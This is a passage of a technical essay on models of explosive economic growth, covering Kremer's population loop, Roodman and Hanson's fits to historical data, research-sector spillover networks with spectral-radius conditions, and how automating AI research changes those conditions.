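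Matching powers in this way quickly shows that an explosive solution exists, but not that an economy starting somewhere else would end up on a similar path. ChatGPT's proof does show this, because it works for any positive starting levels of capital and technology. Johansen and Sornette used their result to explain why separate fits to population and economic data had both put a singularity around 2052. Coupling can explain why the dates agree, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

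An explosion in one kind of productivity spreads to another only if the first helps the second strongly enough. In a fourth example, Aghion and colleagues let AI improve its own productivity at cognitive tasks until that productivity becomes infinite, while also speeding up progress at physical tasks. They consider it clear that productivity at physical tasks would then explode too, but it might not. If cognitive productivity rises like 1/(t*−t) and the yearly improvement at physical tasks is proportional to its square root, the improvements up to t* add up to a finite amount. Physical productivity is then still finite at t*, even though its rate of improvement becomes infinite there.

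### Whether people would keep saving

The loop works only if people invest part of their output. They might consume more of it instead, especially once they are very rich. The models above rule this out by assuming a constant saving rate.

The level of the saving rate affects only the constant c₁, not the threshold, so lower saving delays the singularity without preventing it. To prevent it, the saving rate would have to keep falling quickly towards zero. When α, β and γ are all one half, it would have to fall at least as fast as 1/√K, halving each time the capital stock quadrupled.

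Trammell and Korinek argue that people who plan ahead would not cut their saving so quickly. Their argument uses the Euler equation, a standard condition for the best way to spread consumption over time. If someone has chosen well, they can't gain by consuming slightly less today, investing the difference and consuming the proceeds later. This implies

c_t/c_0 = (e^(−ρt) R_t)^(1/η)

where c_t is consumption at time t, R_t is what one unit invested today will be worth by then, and ρ measures impatience. The parameter η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. A high η means that they have little use for more.

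Trammell and Korinek apply this to fully automated goods production, where output is AK and the return on capital is A. If A grows at a constant rate, the interest rate grows exponentially and R_t grows double-exponentially. Raising R_t to the power 1/η slows this growth but doesn't change its form, so consumption also grows double-exponentially. Consumption can't outgrow output forever, so output has to grow at least this fast.

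For example, suppose the interest rate starts at 5 percent and doubles every 70 years, while ρ is 1 percent and η is 2. People would want their consumption to grow at 2 percent a year at first, 4.5 percent a year after 70 years and 9.5 percent a year after 140 years. They can only do this if they keep investing.

The argument fails if η rises without bound, and quickly enough, as people get richer. They would then be so close to having everything they want that they would not save even for enormous returns. This seems possible for some people, but it would have to be true of almost everyone who owns capital, since those who kept saving would soon own most of it.

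Trammell and Korinek's calculation is for a Type I explosion, but the same reasoning applies to the two-stock loop. When α, β and γ are all one half, capital near the singularity grows at a rate of 6/(t*−t) and output at 7/(t*−t). The return on capital also rises in proportion to 1/(t*−t). If people earn capital's marginal product in goods production and η is 2, a constant saving rate of about 21 percent satisfies the Euler equation, which makes the assumption of constant saving less arbitrary.

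Automation could also change saving by changing who receives income. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues, who emphasise that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income. Moving income from wages to capital would then raise saving. Other economists study the case in which retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it soon, so the same shift would lower saving.

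Incentives to do research may be a more serious problem than incentives to save. A company that pays for an innovation earns a profit only until someone else makes a better one, and in a growth explosion that could happen almost immediately. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need one step by machines and another by people. As the machines get faster, each innovation becomes obsolete sooner, so companies have less reason to pay for the human step, and growth can slow instead of accelerating. The two-stock model leaves this out, because in its research equation, capital produces ideas whether or not anyone profits from them.

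## Population as the growing input, and the end of that loop

For most of history, population was the input that grew along with output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, describes a loop in which better technology feeds more people and more people have more ideas. If this is right, the world economy may have followed a hyperbolic path for thousands of years and then left it.

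### Kremer's model

Output, which is mostly food, depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A P^(1−μ) T^μ

P is the population, T is the fixed amount of land, and μ is land's share of income. Kremer considers one third a high estimate of μ, because landlords usually get less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies include some work other than farming.

If we set T to one, income per person is A/P^μ. It falls as the population grows, because more people share the same land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Suppose technology doubles. Income per person also doubles at first, and the population starts to grow. With μ = 1/3, the population has to grow eightfold before income returns to subsistence. In general, population is proportional to A^(1/μ).

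A larger population also contains more potential inventors, so P can take the place of research input in the ideas production function:

dA/dt ∝ P^λ A^(1−β) ∝ A^(1−β+λ/μ)

Growth is hyperbolic when this last exponent is above one, that is, when λ/μ > β. With λ = 1 and μ = 1/3, β has to be below 3.

The loop gain is λ/(μβ), which has the same form as for ideas and capital, except that land's share replaces labour's because land is now the input that can't grow. If the economy also uses capital, land's share is smaller and the condition is easier to meet. With μ = 0.1, any β below 10 satisfies the condition.

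Technology is hard to measure over long periods, so Kremer turns the result into a prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to P^(λ−μβ). In the simplest version, λ is one and β is zero, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

### Testing the model

Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BC, when it was perhaps 125,000, to 1990, when it was 5.3 billion. For each of 37 periods, Kremer compared the growth rate with the population at the start. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the simplest version requires. When Kremer estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it at one, the result was 1.03 with the full data and 1.22 with data ending in 1960. Weighting all periods equally, regardless of length, gave 1.43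 and 0.91 respectively.

Extrapolating Kremer's fitted line from the population of 1990 gives a singularity at about 2026, though Kremer did not forecast one. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

A second test compares regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. All else being equal, a larger region would have started with more people and therefore more inventors. In 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs, fire-making and tools with handles. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that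 if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the five regions ending up in this order would be 1 in 120. This is suggestive, but five cases are very few, and a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

The population data can't determine λ and β separately. A growth rate proportional to population would also occur if λ were zero and β about −3, so that technology sped up its own growth regardless of population. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which would have raised its growth rate eightfold. Kremer combines the historical exponent of one with modern growth rates of 2 percent for technology and 1 percent for population. This gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and therefore a loop gain of 6.

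The economy-wide β of about 3.1 used earlier, with λ = 1, gives a loop gain of only 0.97, just too low for hyperbolic growth. The estimates differ mainly because Kremer's calculation assumes that research grows no faster than population, whereas the later estimate measures research effort directly, which has grown much faster. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated from recent data. It isn't obvious which estimate is better for the distant past, when most invention was tinkering by farmers and craftsmen.

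### A model with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output. Informally, the equation is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here s measures how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, δ is negative if what they have built up decays, and B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. B equals p − 1 in the power-law equation, so without shocks, any B above zero leads to a singularity. Shocks affect all later growth. An epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel, and everything that depends on it, by a thousand years. Kremer's method left out this accumulation of shocks.

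Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. They combine population estimates with economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for income per person, which go back to the year 1. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year. The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. In half of the futures simulated from the 2019 level, output reaches infinity by 2047.

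Other versions of the output series give median dates between 2041 and 2060, and population alone gives 2175. Roodman's estimate of B for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method.

According to the fitted equation, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. That figure is too extreme to trust as a real-world estimate because it assumes the equation and its parameters are correct, and the equation has clear faults. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the equation predicts, and since 1960 output has fallen increasingly behind the predicted acceleration. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data delayed the median date by sixteen years, to 2047.

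Roodman does not expect infinite output either, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. The instability could also make output fall. In one simulation, production uses up natural resources, and output accelerates towards an explosion but then collapses to zero.

### One curve or several phases

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once farming took over. In the industrial period, output doubles every 6.3 years at the full growth rate, which the economy is still approaching.

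A similar model, a sum of four exponentials, missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. But the sum of exponentials should fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. Its forecast is more convincing. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version did worse on this test, predicting 22-fold growth.

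Hanson's reading allows for another acceleration. If the next change of mode resembles earlier ones, output might be doubling about every two weeks within a century. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that the same reasoning then applies again, so a still faster mode would follow within days and the sequence would end in a singularity after all. This extrapolates a long way from two or three transitions.

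The ancient data may be too poor to decide between the two readings. Garfinkel found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For earlier dates, Roodman uses a 1960 estimate that multiplies an assumed inhabited area by an assumed population density. With this method, estimated population can grow simply because people spread to new land.

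Errors in early population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. Kremer's data put the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies average growth of 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 and 0.061 percent after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year. That figure is well within the 75 percent margin of error that one database Roodman uses gives for that year.

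The studies also don't provide independent evidence. Kremer and Roodman both take most of their premodern population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson uses DeLong's (1998) output estimates, which are based on Kremer's population series.

Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the data for the year 1 are too noisy to show acceleration, but argued that this mostly removes evidence rather than favouring separate phases. Growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and a few clean exponentials fit that period badly. Hanson can fit this acceleration only by making the transition to industry so gradual that the industrial mode does not overtake farming until 2020.

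Roodman also objected that Garfinkel mainly tests whether B is one, meaning that growth is proportional to output, when any B above zero would be enough for a singularity. That is correct, but noisy data make it hard to show even that B was above zero before about 1500. The population loop remains a plausible explanation of a real acceleration, but nobody has shown that it operated steadily for ten thousand years.

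### Why the population loop ended

The loop requires extra income to produce extra people. But in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, people began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, first in the richest countries and later in most others. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at around 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 percent.

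Kremer lists several possible causes. When wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income to spend time on children. Parents may also choose to have fewer children and give each a better education. Oded Galor, whom Roodman cites, argues that new technology encouraged this choice by making education more valuable.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to income, and acceleration eventually ends the loop. With a land share of one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. Once technology improves by 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent a year, which the world's population has never done. Income therefore rises, and above a certain level people respond by having fewer children. Population never becomes infinite, unlike in the simple version of the model.

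After the transition, labour is no longer an accumulable input. Capital still grows with output, but the loop between capital and ideas is much weaker, with a gain of only about 0.05 under the illustrative values used earlier. Technology then grows at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, as in the semi-endogenous model.

This agrees fairly well with what happened. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since around 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration among the successes of semi-endogenous growth theory.

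The steady 2 percent growth is harder to explain. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed about the same. In Jones's explanation, more schooling and a rising share of people in research made up the difference, but such a close match would have to be partly a coincidence.

The history therefore gives only moderate support to the claim that removing an accumulable input can end acceleration, because the transition is a single episode and has other possible explanations. If the industrial revolution was a one-off change, growth would have levelled off anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention theories in which institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of inventors.

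Replacing people with machines would not necessarily restart the acceleration. Ideas may now be harder to find than they were in 1800, or machines may be unable to do everything that additional people did. The new loop also needs a gain above one, and we cannot infer its gain from that of the old loop.

### Davidson's argument for a restart

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that we should still expect a restart if AI could replace people very effectively in both production and research. Davidson used "explosive" to mean growth of world output above 30 percent a year, with or without a singularity. Before about 1880, in this account, more ideas led to more output, which led to more people and then more ideas. With such AI, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Because the old loop had produced accelerating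 growth, Davidson expected by default that the new one would too.

Davidson also argued that many growth models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour, and that even someone who trusts none of the models should hesitate to rule out another acceleration. World output growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so 120 years of steady growth is weak evidence that the growth rate can never rise tenfold again.

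In a survey that Davidson discusses, economists forecast growth to 2100, and all of them were at least 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year. Davidson replied that the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI. These omissions weaken the survey as evidence against a restart.

Other objections were that growth of 30 percent would be far faster than any the world has seen, that no part of the economy was growing explosively in 2021, and that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back the rest. Davidson found some of these partly convincing and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

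Garfinkel questions whether the old loop caused a long acceleration at all, which affects Davidson's first argument most. Erdil and Besiroglu think the case for explosive growth would remain persuasive even if this account of history were wrong, because it also follows from how the models represent production and research. But history would then provide no independent support, and the argument would depend entirely on the models.

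Davidson also considered stagnation highly plausible. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Without machines to replace them, income per person will probably also grow more slowly.

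## Several research sectors that speed up one another

The loops described so far treat technology as a single quantity, A, but researchers work in separate fields and use one another's results. Better chips let programmers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design the next chips. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition under which growth explodes in a network of such research sectors. Growth in two linked sectors can explode even if each would slow down on its own, and it can do so even if no research is automated.

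### Software and hardware

Let A_S be the level of software technology and A_H the level of hardware technology. Each sector has its own ideas production function, which now includes the other sector's technology:

dA_S/dt = R_S A_S^(1−β_S) A_H^(φ_S)

dA_H/dt = R_H A_H^(1−β_H) A_S^(φ_H)

To keep the formulas short, λ is one in both sectors. The exponent φ_S measures the spillover from hardware to software. At φ_S = 0.8, doubling the level of hardware makes software research 74 percent more productive. (These exponents are different from the φ that many papers write for 1−β.)

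Both β_S and β_H are above zero, so without spillovers a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. Now suppose that hardware becomes 1 percent better and stays that way. Software eventually ends up φ_S/β_S percent above the path it would otherwise have followed, and each percent of better software raises hardware by φ_H/β_H percent. Multiplying the two effects gives

loop gain = φ_S φ_H/(β_S β_H)

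Growth explodes when φ_S φ_H is greater than β_S β_H, so a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. For example, if β_S and β_H are both 1, then φ_S = 0.1 and φ_H = 11 meet the condition.

Take β_S = β_H = 1, φ_S = 0.8 and φ_H = 1.0, and let research input in each sector grow by 1 percent a year. Without spillovers, technology in each sector would also grow by 1 percent a year. With spillovers, growth in a sector is constant only if it equals the growth of research input plus the help from the other sector. In percent per year, this means

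g_S = 1 + 0.8 g_H

g_H = 1 + 1.0 g_S

The solution is 9 percent for software and 10 percent for hardware.

The loop gain in this example is 0.8. As it approaches one, the long-run growth rates rise steeply. Raising φ_H from 1.0 to 1.2 increases them to 45 percent for software and 55 percent for hardware. At φ_H = 1.25 the loop gain is one, and the two equations have no solution. At φ_H = 1.5 they have a solution again, but its growth rates of −9 percent for software and −12.5 percent for hardware are impossible because technology never gets worse in this model. The actual growth rates increase without limit instead of settling at constant values.

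### The phase diagram

A phase diagram, with software's growth rate on the horizontal axis and hardware's on the vertical axis, shows how the two rates change from any starting point. Along one line, hardware improves just fast enough to keep software's growth rate constant. Software's growth rate rises to the left of this line and falls to the right. Along a second line, hardware's growth rate is constant. It rises below this line and falls above it.

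The software line has a slope of β_S/φ_S, which is 1.25 in the example, and the hardware line has a slope of φ_H/β_H. With φ_H = 1.0, the software line is steeper, and the lines cross where software grows by 9 percent and hardware by 10 percent. Growth in both sectors rises towards these rates if both start slow, and falls towards them if both start much faster.

With φ_H = 1.5, the hardware line is steeper and the lines never cross. The space between them widens towards the upper right, and both growth rates rise anywhere inside it. An economy that starts outside this space soon enters it. For example, if hardware is growing very fast and software slowly, hardware growth slows and software growth speeds up until both growth rates are rising. After that, neither growth rate falls again.

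If φ_H jumped to 1.5 while software was growing by 9 percent a year and hardware by 10 percent, both technologies would become infinite after about 74 years. After 50 years, software would be growing by about 33 percent a year and hardware by about 46 percent.

When the loop gain is just below one, growth on the balanced path is fast, but the sectors can also take a long time to reach it. With φ_H = 1.0 and both sectors initially growing by about 1 percent, software growth would take roughly two centuries to reach 4.5 percent, half its long-run rate.

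### The condition for any number of sectors

With more sectors, technology in sector i follows

dA_i/dt = R_i^(λ_i) A_i^(1−β_i) × (the product of A_j^(φ_ij) over all other sectors j)

where φ_ij is the spillover from sector j to sector i. Checking every loop separately is no longer enough. Imagine three sectors in which a 1 percent improvement in any one of them eventually raises each of the others by 0.6 percent. A loop between two sectors has a gain of only 0.36, and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216. But if all three sectors improve by 1 percent, each gets 0.6 percent from both of the others, or 1.2 percent in total. The system explodes, although any two of the sectors without the third would not.

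Davidson and colleagues collect the ratios φ_ij/β_i in a matrix, M, to count all the loops at once. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which sector i eventually improves after a lasting 1 percent improvement in sector j, if the other sectors don't change. Multiplying a list of improvements by M gives the improvements they cause in the next round.

For some lists, this multiplication changes every number by the same factor. Such a list is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor is its eigenvalue. In the three-sector example, equal improvements in all sectors form an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.2. This is also the matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For two sectors, the spectral radius is the square root of the loop gain, because a trip around the loop takes two rounds. It is about 0.89 in the software and hardware example with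 φ_H = 1.0, and about 1.10 with φ_H = 1.5.

Proposition 1 of the paper distinguishes three cases by whether the spectral radius is below, equal to or above one. The outcome in the first two cases also depends on whether research inputs grow. The table assumes that every β is above zero and that every sector influences every other, directly or indirectly.

| Spectral radius of M | Constant research inputs | Research inputs that grow at constant rates |
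|---|---|---|
| Below one | Growth rates fall towards zero | Balanced growth path |
| Exactly one | Exponential growth | Growth rates rise exponentially, without a singularity |
| Above one | Finite-time singularity | Finite-time singularity |

The sectors' λ values don't appear in M, so as long as research inputs come from outside the model, duplicated work slows progress but doesn't affect whether growth explodes.

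If the spectral radius is below one, the matrix also gives the long-run growth rates. Let h be the list of growth rates that the sectors would have without spillovers, and g the list of their actual growth rates. On a balanced growth path, g = h + Mg. Solving for g gives

g = (I − M)^(−1) h = h + Mh + M²h + …

where I is the identity matrix. Economists call (I − M)^(−1) the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who used the same calculation to trace demand through industries that supply one another. For software in the example, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.64 + …, which comes to 9. Here the initial 1 is the growth that comes from more software researchers, the first 0.8 comes from better hardware, and the second 0.8 comes from software's own effect on hardware. The sum converges only if the spectral radius is below one. Above one, the inverse usually still exists, but it produces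 meaningless answers such as the −9 percent above.

### Following the sector that lags most

The proof has to show that one slow sector cannot hold back all the others. If every sector influences every other at least indirectly, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that M has an eigenvector v with all positive entries, whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius σ. We can use v as a benchmark for how fast each sector should grow relative to the others.

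From the equation for A_i, the growth rate of sector i changes according to

(1/g_i) dg_i/dt = (growth from research input) + (sum of φ_ij g_j over the other sectors) − β_i g_i

Now find the sector in which g_i/v_i is lowest, and call this lowest value m. This sector lags furthest behind the standard, so its own growth rate is m v_i and every other sector j grows at a rate of at least m v_j. Because v is an eigenvector, the spillovers that reach the lagging sector add up to at least σβ_i m v_i. Its diminishing returns take away only β_i m v_i. If research input doesn't shrink, this gives

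(1/m) dm/dt ≥ (σ − 1) β_i v_i m

With σ above one, even the lagging sector accelerates. If a different sector falls behind later, the inequality then applies to that sector, so dm/dt is always at least cm², where c is (σ − 1) times the smallest β_i v_i in the network. This lower bound follows the power-law equation with an exponent of 2, so m and all the growth rates become infinite at a finite date.

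When σ is at most one, we instead follow the sector with the highest g_i/v_i. Spillovers to this sector at most offset its diminishing returns, so only growing research inputs can raise its growth rate. If these inputs grow at constant rates, growth rates rise at most exponentially, which rules out a singularity.

### Influence in one direction

A network is irreducible if every sector affects every other, directly or through a chain of other sectors. Without this property, some sectors can explode while the rest do not.

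With only two sectors, a one-way influence cannot cause an explosion, however strong it is. Suppose software speeds up hardware research with φ_H = 100, but hardware doesn't speed up software research. If both β equal 1 and research inputs grow by 1 percent a year, software grows by 1 percent a year and hardware by 101 percent. Hardware's growth is very fast but still exponential at a constant rate, because its progress doesn't feed back into software.

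We can add mathematics and drug research to the exploding pair with φ_S = 0.8 and φ_H = 1.5. In this example, mathematics helps software but gets no help from it, while drug research uses better hardware but contributes nothing to the other three sectors. Drug research accelerates together with the exploding pair, but mathematics continues at its old pace, because an exploding sector speeds up only the sectors that depend on it. In reality software helps mathematicians too, and even a little help would make mathematics part of the feedback loop.

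Drug research may stay finite, for the reason given earlier for physical tasks. Close to the singularity, hardware in this example grows like 1/(t*−t)^12.5, so drug research becomes infinite only if it depends on hardware with an exponent of at least 0.08. With a lower exponent, its growth rate becomes infinite but its level stays finite. The same can happen to a weakly connected sector even in an irreducible network, so the theorem guarantees that growth rates become infinite in every sector, but not that technology levels do.

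### Models that assume balanced growth

Economists who studied research networks earlier usually assumed parameters that rule out explosive growth. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, give each sector spillover exponents, including one for its own past knowledge, and assume that each sector's exponents sum to one. They state that this assumption leads to sustained and nonexplosive growth.

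In the notation used here, a sector's own exponent is 1−β_i, so the spillovers from all other sectors must add up to β_i. Every row of M then sums to one. The spectral radius of such a matrix lies between its smallest and largest row sums, so it is also one. This puts the network on the boundary between fading growth and an explosion, where a constant number of scientists keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever.

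Solow objected to the same sort of special case in models with one kind of capital. If software and hardware are identical, both β equal one and the number of researchers is constant, each sector follows the earlier power-law equation, with p equal to the spillover. Growth then stays constant only if the spillover is exactly one, and nothing in the model explains why it should be.

Another difference is that Liu and Ma make the growth rate of a sector's knowledge depend on the logarithm of new innovation relative to existing knowledge, while Davidson and colleagues use a power. The logarithms of the knowledge stocks in Liu and Ma's model therefore follow a linear system. If the spectral radius were above one, these logarithms would grow exponentially and the stocks double-exponentially, which is a Type I explosion and not a singularity. So the network determines where the threshold lies,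 but what happens beyond it also depends on how research effort turns into progress.

In a related model of innovation networks, Huang finds that the growth rate of knowledge equals the spectral radius. This happens, for example, when each sector's knowledge grows each year by a weighted sum of all the sectors' stocks. In that case, a spectral radius above one means only that knowledge grows by more than 100 percent a year. The threshold of one applies when spillovers multiply one another, as in the power-law model.

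The assumption of constant returns suits Liu and Ma's purpose, which is to find how a country should divide its scientists among fields. The best division depends on another eigenvector of the network, which they call innovation centrality. It measures how much research in each field contributes to long-run growth through all the fields that build on it, directly or indirectly. A planner who cares only about the distant future would divide scientists in proportion to this measure, while a very impatient planner would ignore spillovers and divide them according to current consumer demand. For planners in between, the best division comes from a Leontief inverse in which each further round of spillovers counts for less, because its benefits arrive later.

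Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, avoid an explosion without assuming exactly constant returns. Their industries do research with capital as well as labour, in the same proportions as in goods production. In the notation used here, they assume that

β/λ > α/(1−α)

where β is an average over the industries that make capital goods. Since the exponent on capital in their research equation is γ = αλ, this is the earlier condition that the loop gain between ideas and capital is below one. With α = 1/3, λ = 1 and β = 3, technology in capital goods grows at 0.4 times the rate of population growth, compared with a third of that rate if people did research without capital.

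This condition allows a range of parameters, so it is much weaker than requiring an exact sum. Ngai and Samaniego then add spillovers between industries and derive balanced-growth equations of the same kind as g = h + Mg. They use these equations to compare industries on a balanced growth path. In the two spillover patterns they examine in detail, industries that benefit more from existing knowledge have faster productivity growth. They don't consider what happens when spillovers are too strong for a balanced growth path. Their later paper, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2011), also attributes most long-run differences between industries to the parameters of knowledge production, including spillovers and how much capital research uses.

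The models also disagree about whether sectors grow at the same rate. In Huang's *Technology Network, Innovation and Growth* and in Liu and Ma's main model, all sectors in the same irreducible network converge to one growth rate. In the software and hardware example, the two growth rates remain different, and Liu and Ma can also get lasting differences by letting the rows of their matrix have different sums. Ngai and Samaniego's data fit lasting differences better. When they compared productivity growth in durable goods over successive five-year periods, the correlation between periods was always at least 80 percent, so the same industries tended to stay ahead.

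### Evidence on spillovers

Liu and Ma estimate their network from more than 36 million patents filed with over 40 patent authorities. They measure the spillover from field j to field i by the share of field i's citations that go to patents in field j. Computing, semiconductors and medical science are among the most central of the 131 fields, so software and hardware are a sensible pair to start with.

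Citations alone don't show that one field's progress causes another's, since something else might stimulate both. Liu and Ma therefore use changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. Innovation later rose in fields that build on the affected fields, but not in fields that the affected fields build on. This is fairly good evidence that spillovers exist and run from cited fields to the fields that cite them.

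The matrix estimated from citation shares doesn't show whether the spectral radius is above one. The shares add up to 100 percent in every field, so each row of the matrix sums to one whether spillovers are weak or strong. The shares show where a field gets its ideas, but not how much faster its research would go if those ideas improved.

Ngai and Samaniego also used patent citations and found that spillovers are relatively weak between industries but large between firms in the same industry. The weak spillovers between industries count against very high values of φ. But strong spillovers within an industry lower its β, and the condition for an explosion depends on the ratio of φ to β. Weak links between industries can therefore matter a great deal if progress within each industry is easy enough. For example, a spillover of 0.25 gives a matrix entry of 1.25 when β is 0.2, roughly the earlier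 estimate for chip density, but only about 0.08 when β is 3.

### Capital as a second source of feedback

Research sectors can also help one another through the economy. Better technology in any sector may raise output, and part of the extra output becomes capital that all sectors can use for research. Let output be

Y = A_S^(a_S) A_H^(a_H) K^α L^(1−α)

where a_S and a_H measure how much software and hardware raise productivity in the rest of the economy. If software becomes 1 percent better, output rises at first by a_S percent, and capital eventually rises by a_S/(1−α) percent. If γ_i is the exponent on capital in sector i's research, the extra capital raises technology in that sector by

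γ_i a_S/((1−α)β_i) percent

The corresponding numbers for all pairs of sectors form a second matrix, E. Unlike M, it can have nonzero entries on the diagonal, because a sector that raises output also helps fund its own research. In Proposition 1*, Davidson and colleagues combine this economic feedback with the technological feedback in M and find that growth explodes when the spectral radius of M + E is above one. With only one sector, M is zero, and if a = 1, E equals γ/((1−α)β), the loop gain of the two-stock model.

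In the earlier example, φ_S is 0.8, φ_H is 1.0 and both β are one, so the spectral radius of M is about 0.89. Let α be 0.4, let both sectors use capital in research with an exponent of 0.2, and let a_S and a_H both be 0.3. A 1 percent improvement in either sector then eventually raises capital by 0.5 percent, which raises technology in both sectors by 0.1 percent. Every entry of E is therefore 0.1, and its spectral radius is 0.2. But the spectral radius of M + E is about 1.09, so the economy explodes even though neither kind of feedback would be strong enough alone.

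Without depreciation, the equation for capital has the same form as the equation for a research sector. 1−α replaces β as the measure of diminishing returns, and the "spillovers" come from the technologies that raise output. The earlier proof therefore still works if we treat capital as one more sector and again follow whichever sector lags most. As in the two-stock model, depreciation slows the early stages but doesn't change the threshold.

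Testing the two matrices separately can miss a loop that runs partly through ideas and partly through capital. Suppose software helps hardware research, but hardware doesn't directly help software research. Only hardware raises output, and only software research uses capital. Each matrix then has a single nonzero entry, off the diagonal, so its spectral radius is zero. But better hardware raises output, higher output pays for more software research, and better software speeds up hardware research. If a 1 percent improvement in hardware eventually raises software by 0.6 percent through capital, and a 1 percent improvement in software raises hardware by 2 percent, the loop gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and growth explodes.

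## How automation changes the condition for explosive growth

Automation adds links to the network of research sectors, because once AI systems do part of the work in a sector, anything that makes AI cheaper or better speeds up that sector too. Davidson and colleagues work out how strong these links have to be for growth to explode. The formulas below all depend on their basic model's assumption that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (θ = 1).

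### AI labour

How much work AI systems can do depends on the chips available and on how well the software uses them. Let Q be the total computing power of the chips that run AI, and let A_S again be the level of software technology. AI labour is then

N = Q A_S

As in Ord's model, doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of software doubles the number of copies of an AI system that can run. Software can also make each copy more capable. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) counts a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

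This definition puts quality and quantity on a single scale, which is questionable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on such a scale, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Davidson and colleagues also include such a share, f, in their basic model, but they take it as given.

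The economy pays for chips out of its output. If it spends a constant fraction s_Q of output on them, and hardware technology A_H measures how much computing power a unit of output buys, then

dQ/dt = s_Q A_H Y − δQ

On a balanced growth path, computing power has to grow as fast as A_H Y, so its growth rate is the growth rate of output plus that of hardware technology. Better software adds to this. The growth rate of AI labour, c, is therefore

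c = g_Y + g_H + g_S

Better designs benefit only new chips, so computing power lags behind hardware technology for a while, but the lag doesn't change the long-run relation.

### How automation rewrites the exponents

Suppose AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research. As in Zeira's model of tasks, research input becomes

R_S = N^(f_S) L_S^(1−f_S)

where L_S is the number of human software researchers. If this number is constant, the ideas production function for software becomes

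dA_S/dt ∝ Q^(λ_S f_S) A_S^(1−β_S+λ_S f_S)

Without automation, the exponent on A_S is 1−β_S. Automation raises it by λ_S f_S, because better software supplies more researchers. With λ_S = 1, β_S = 1 and half the tasks automated, software research behaves as if β_S were 0.5.

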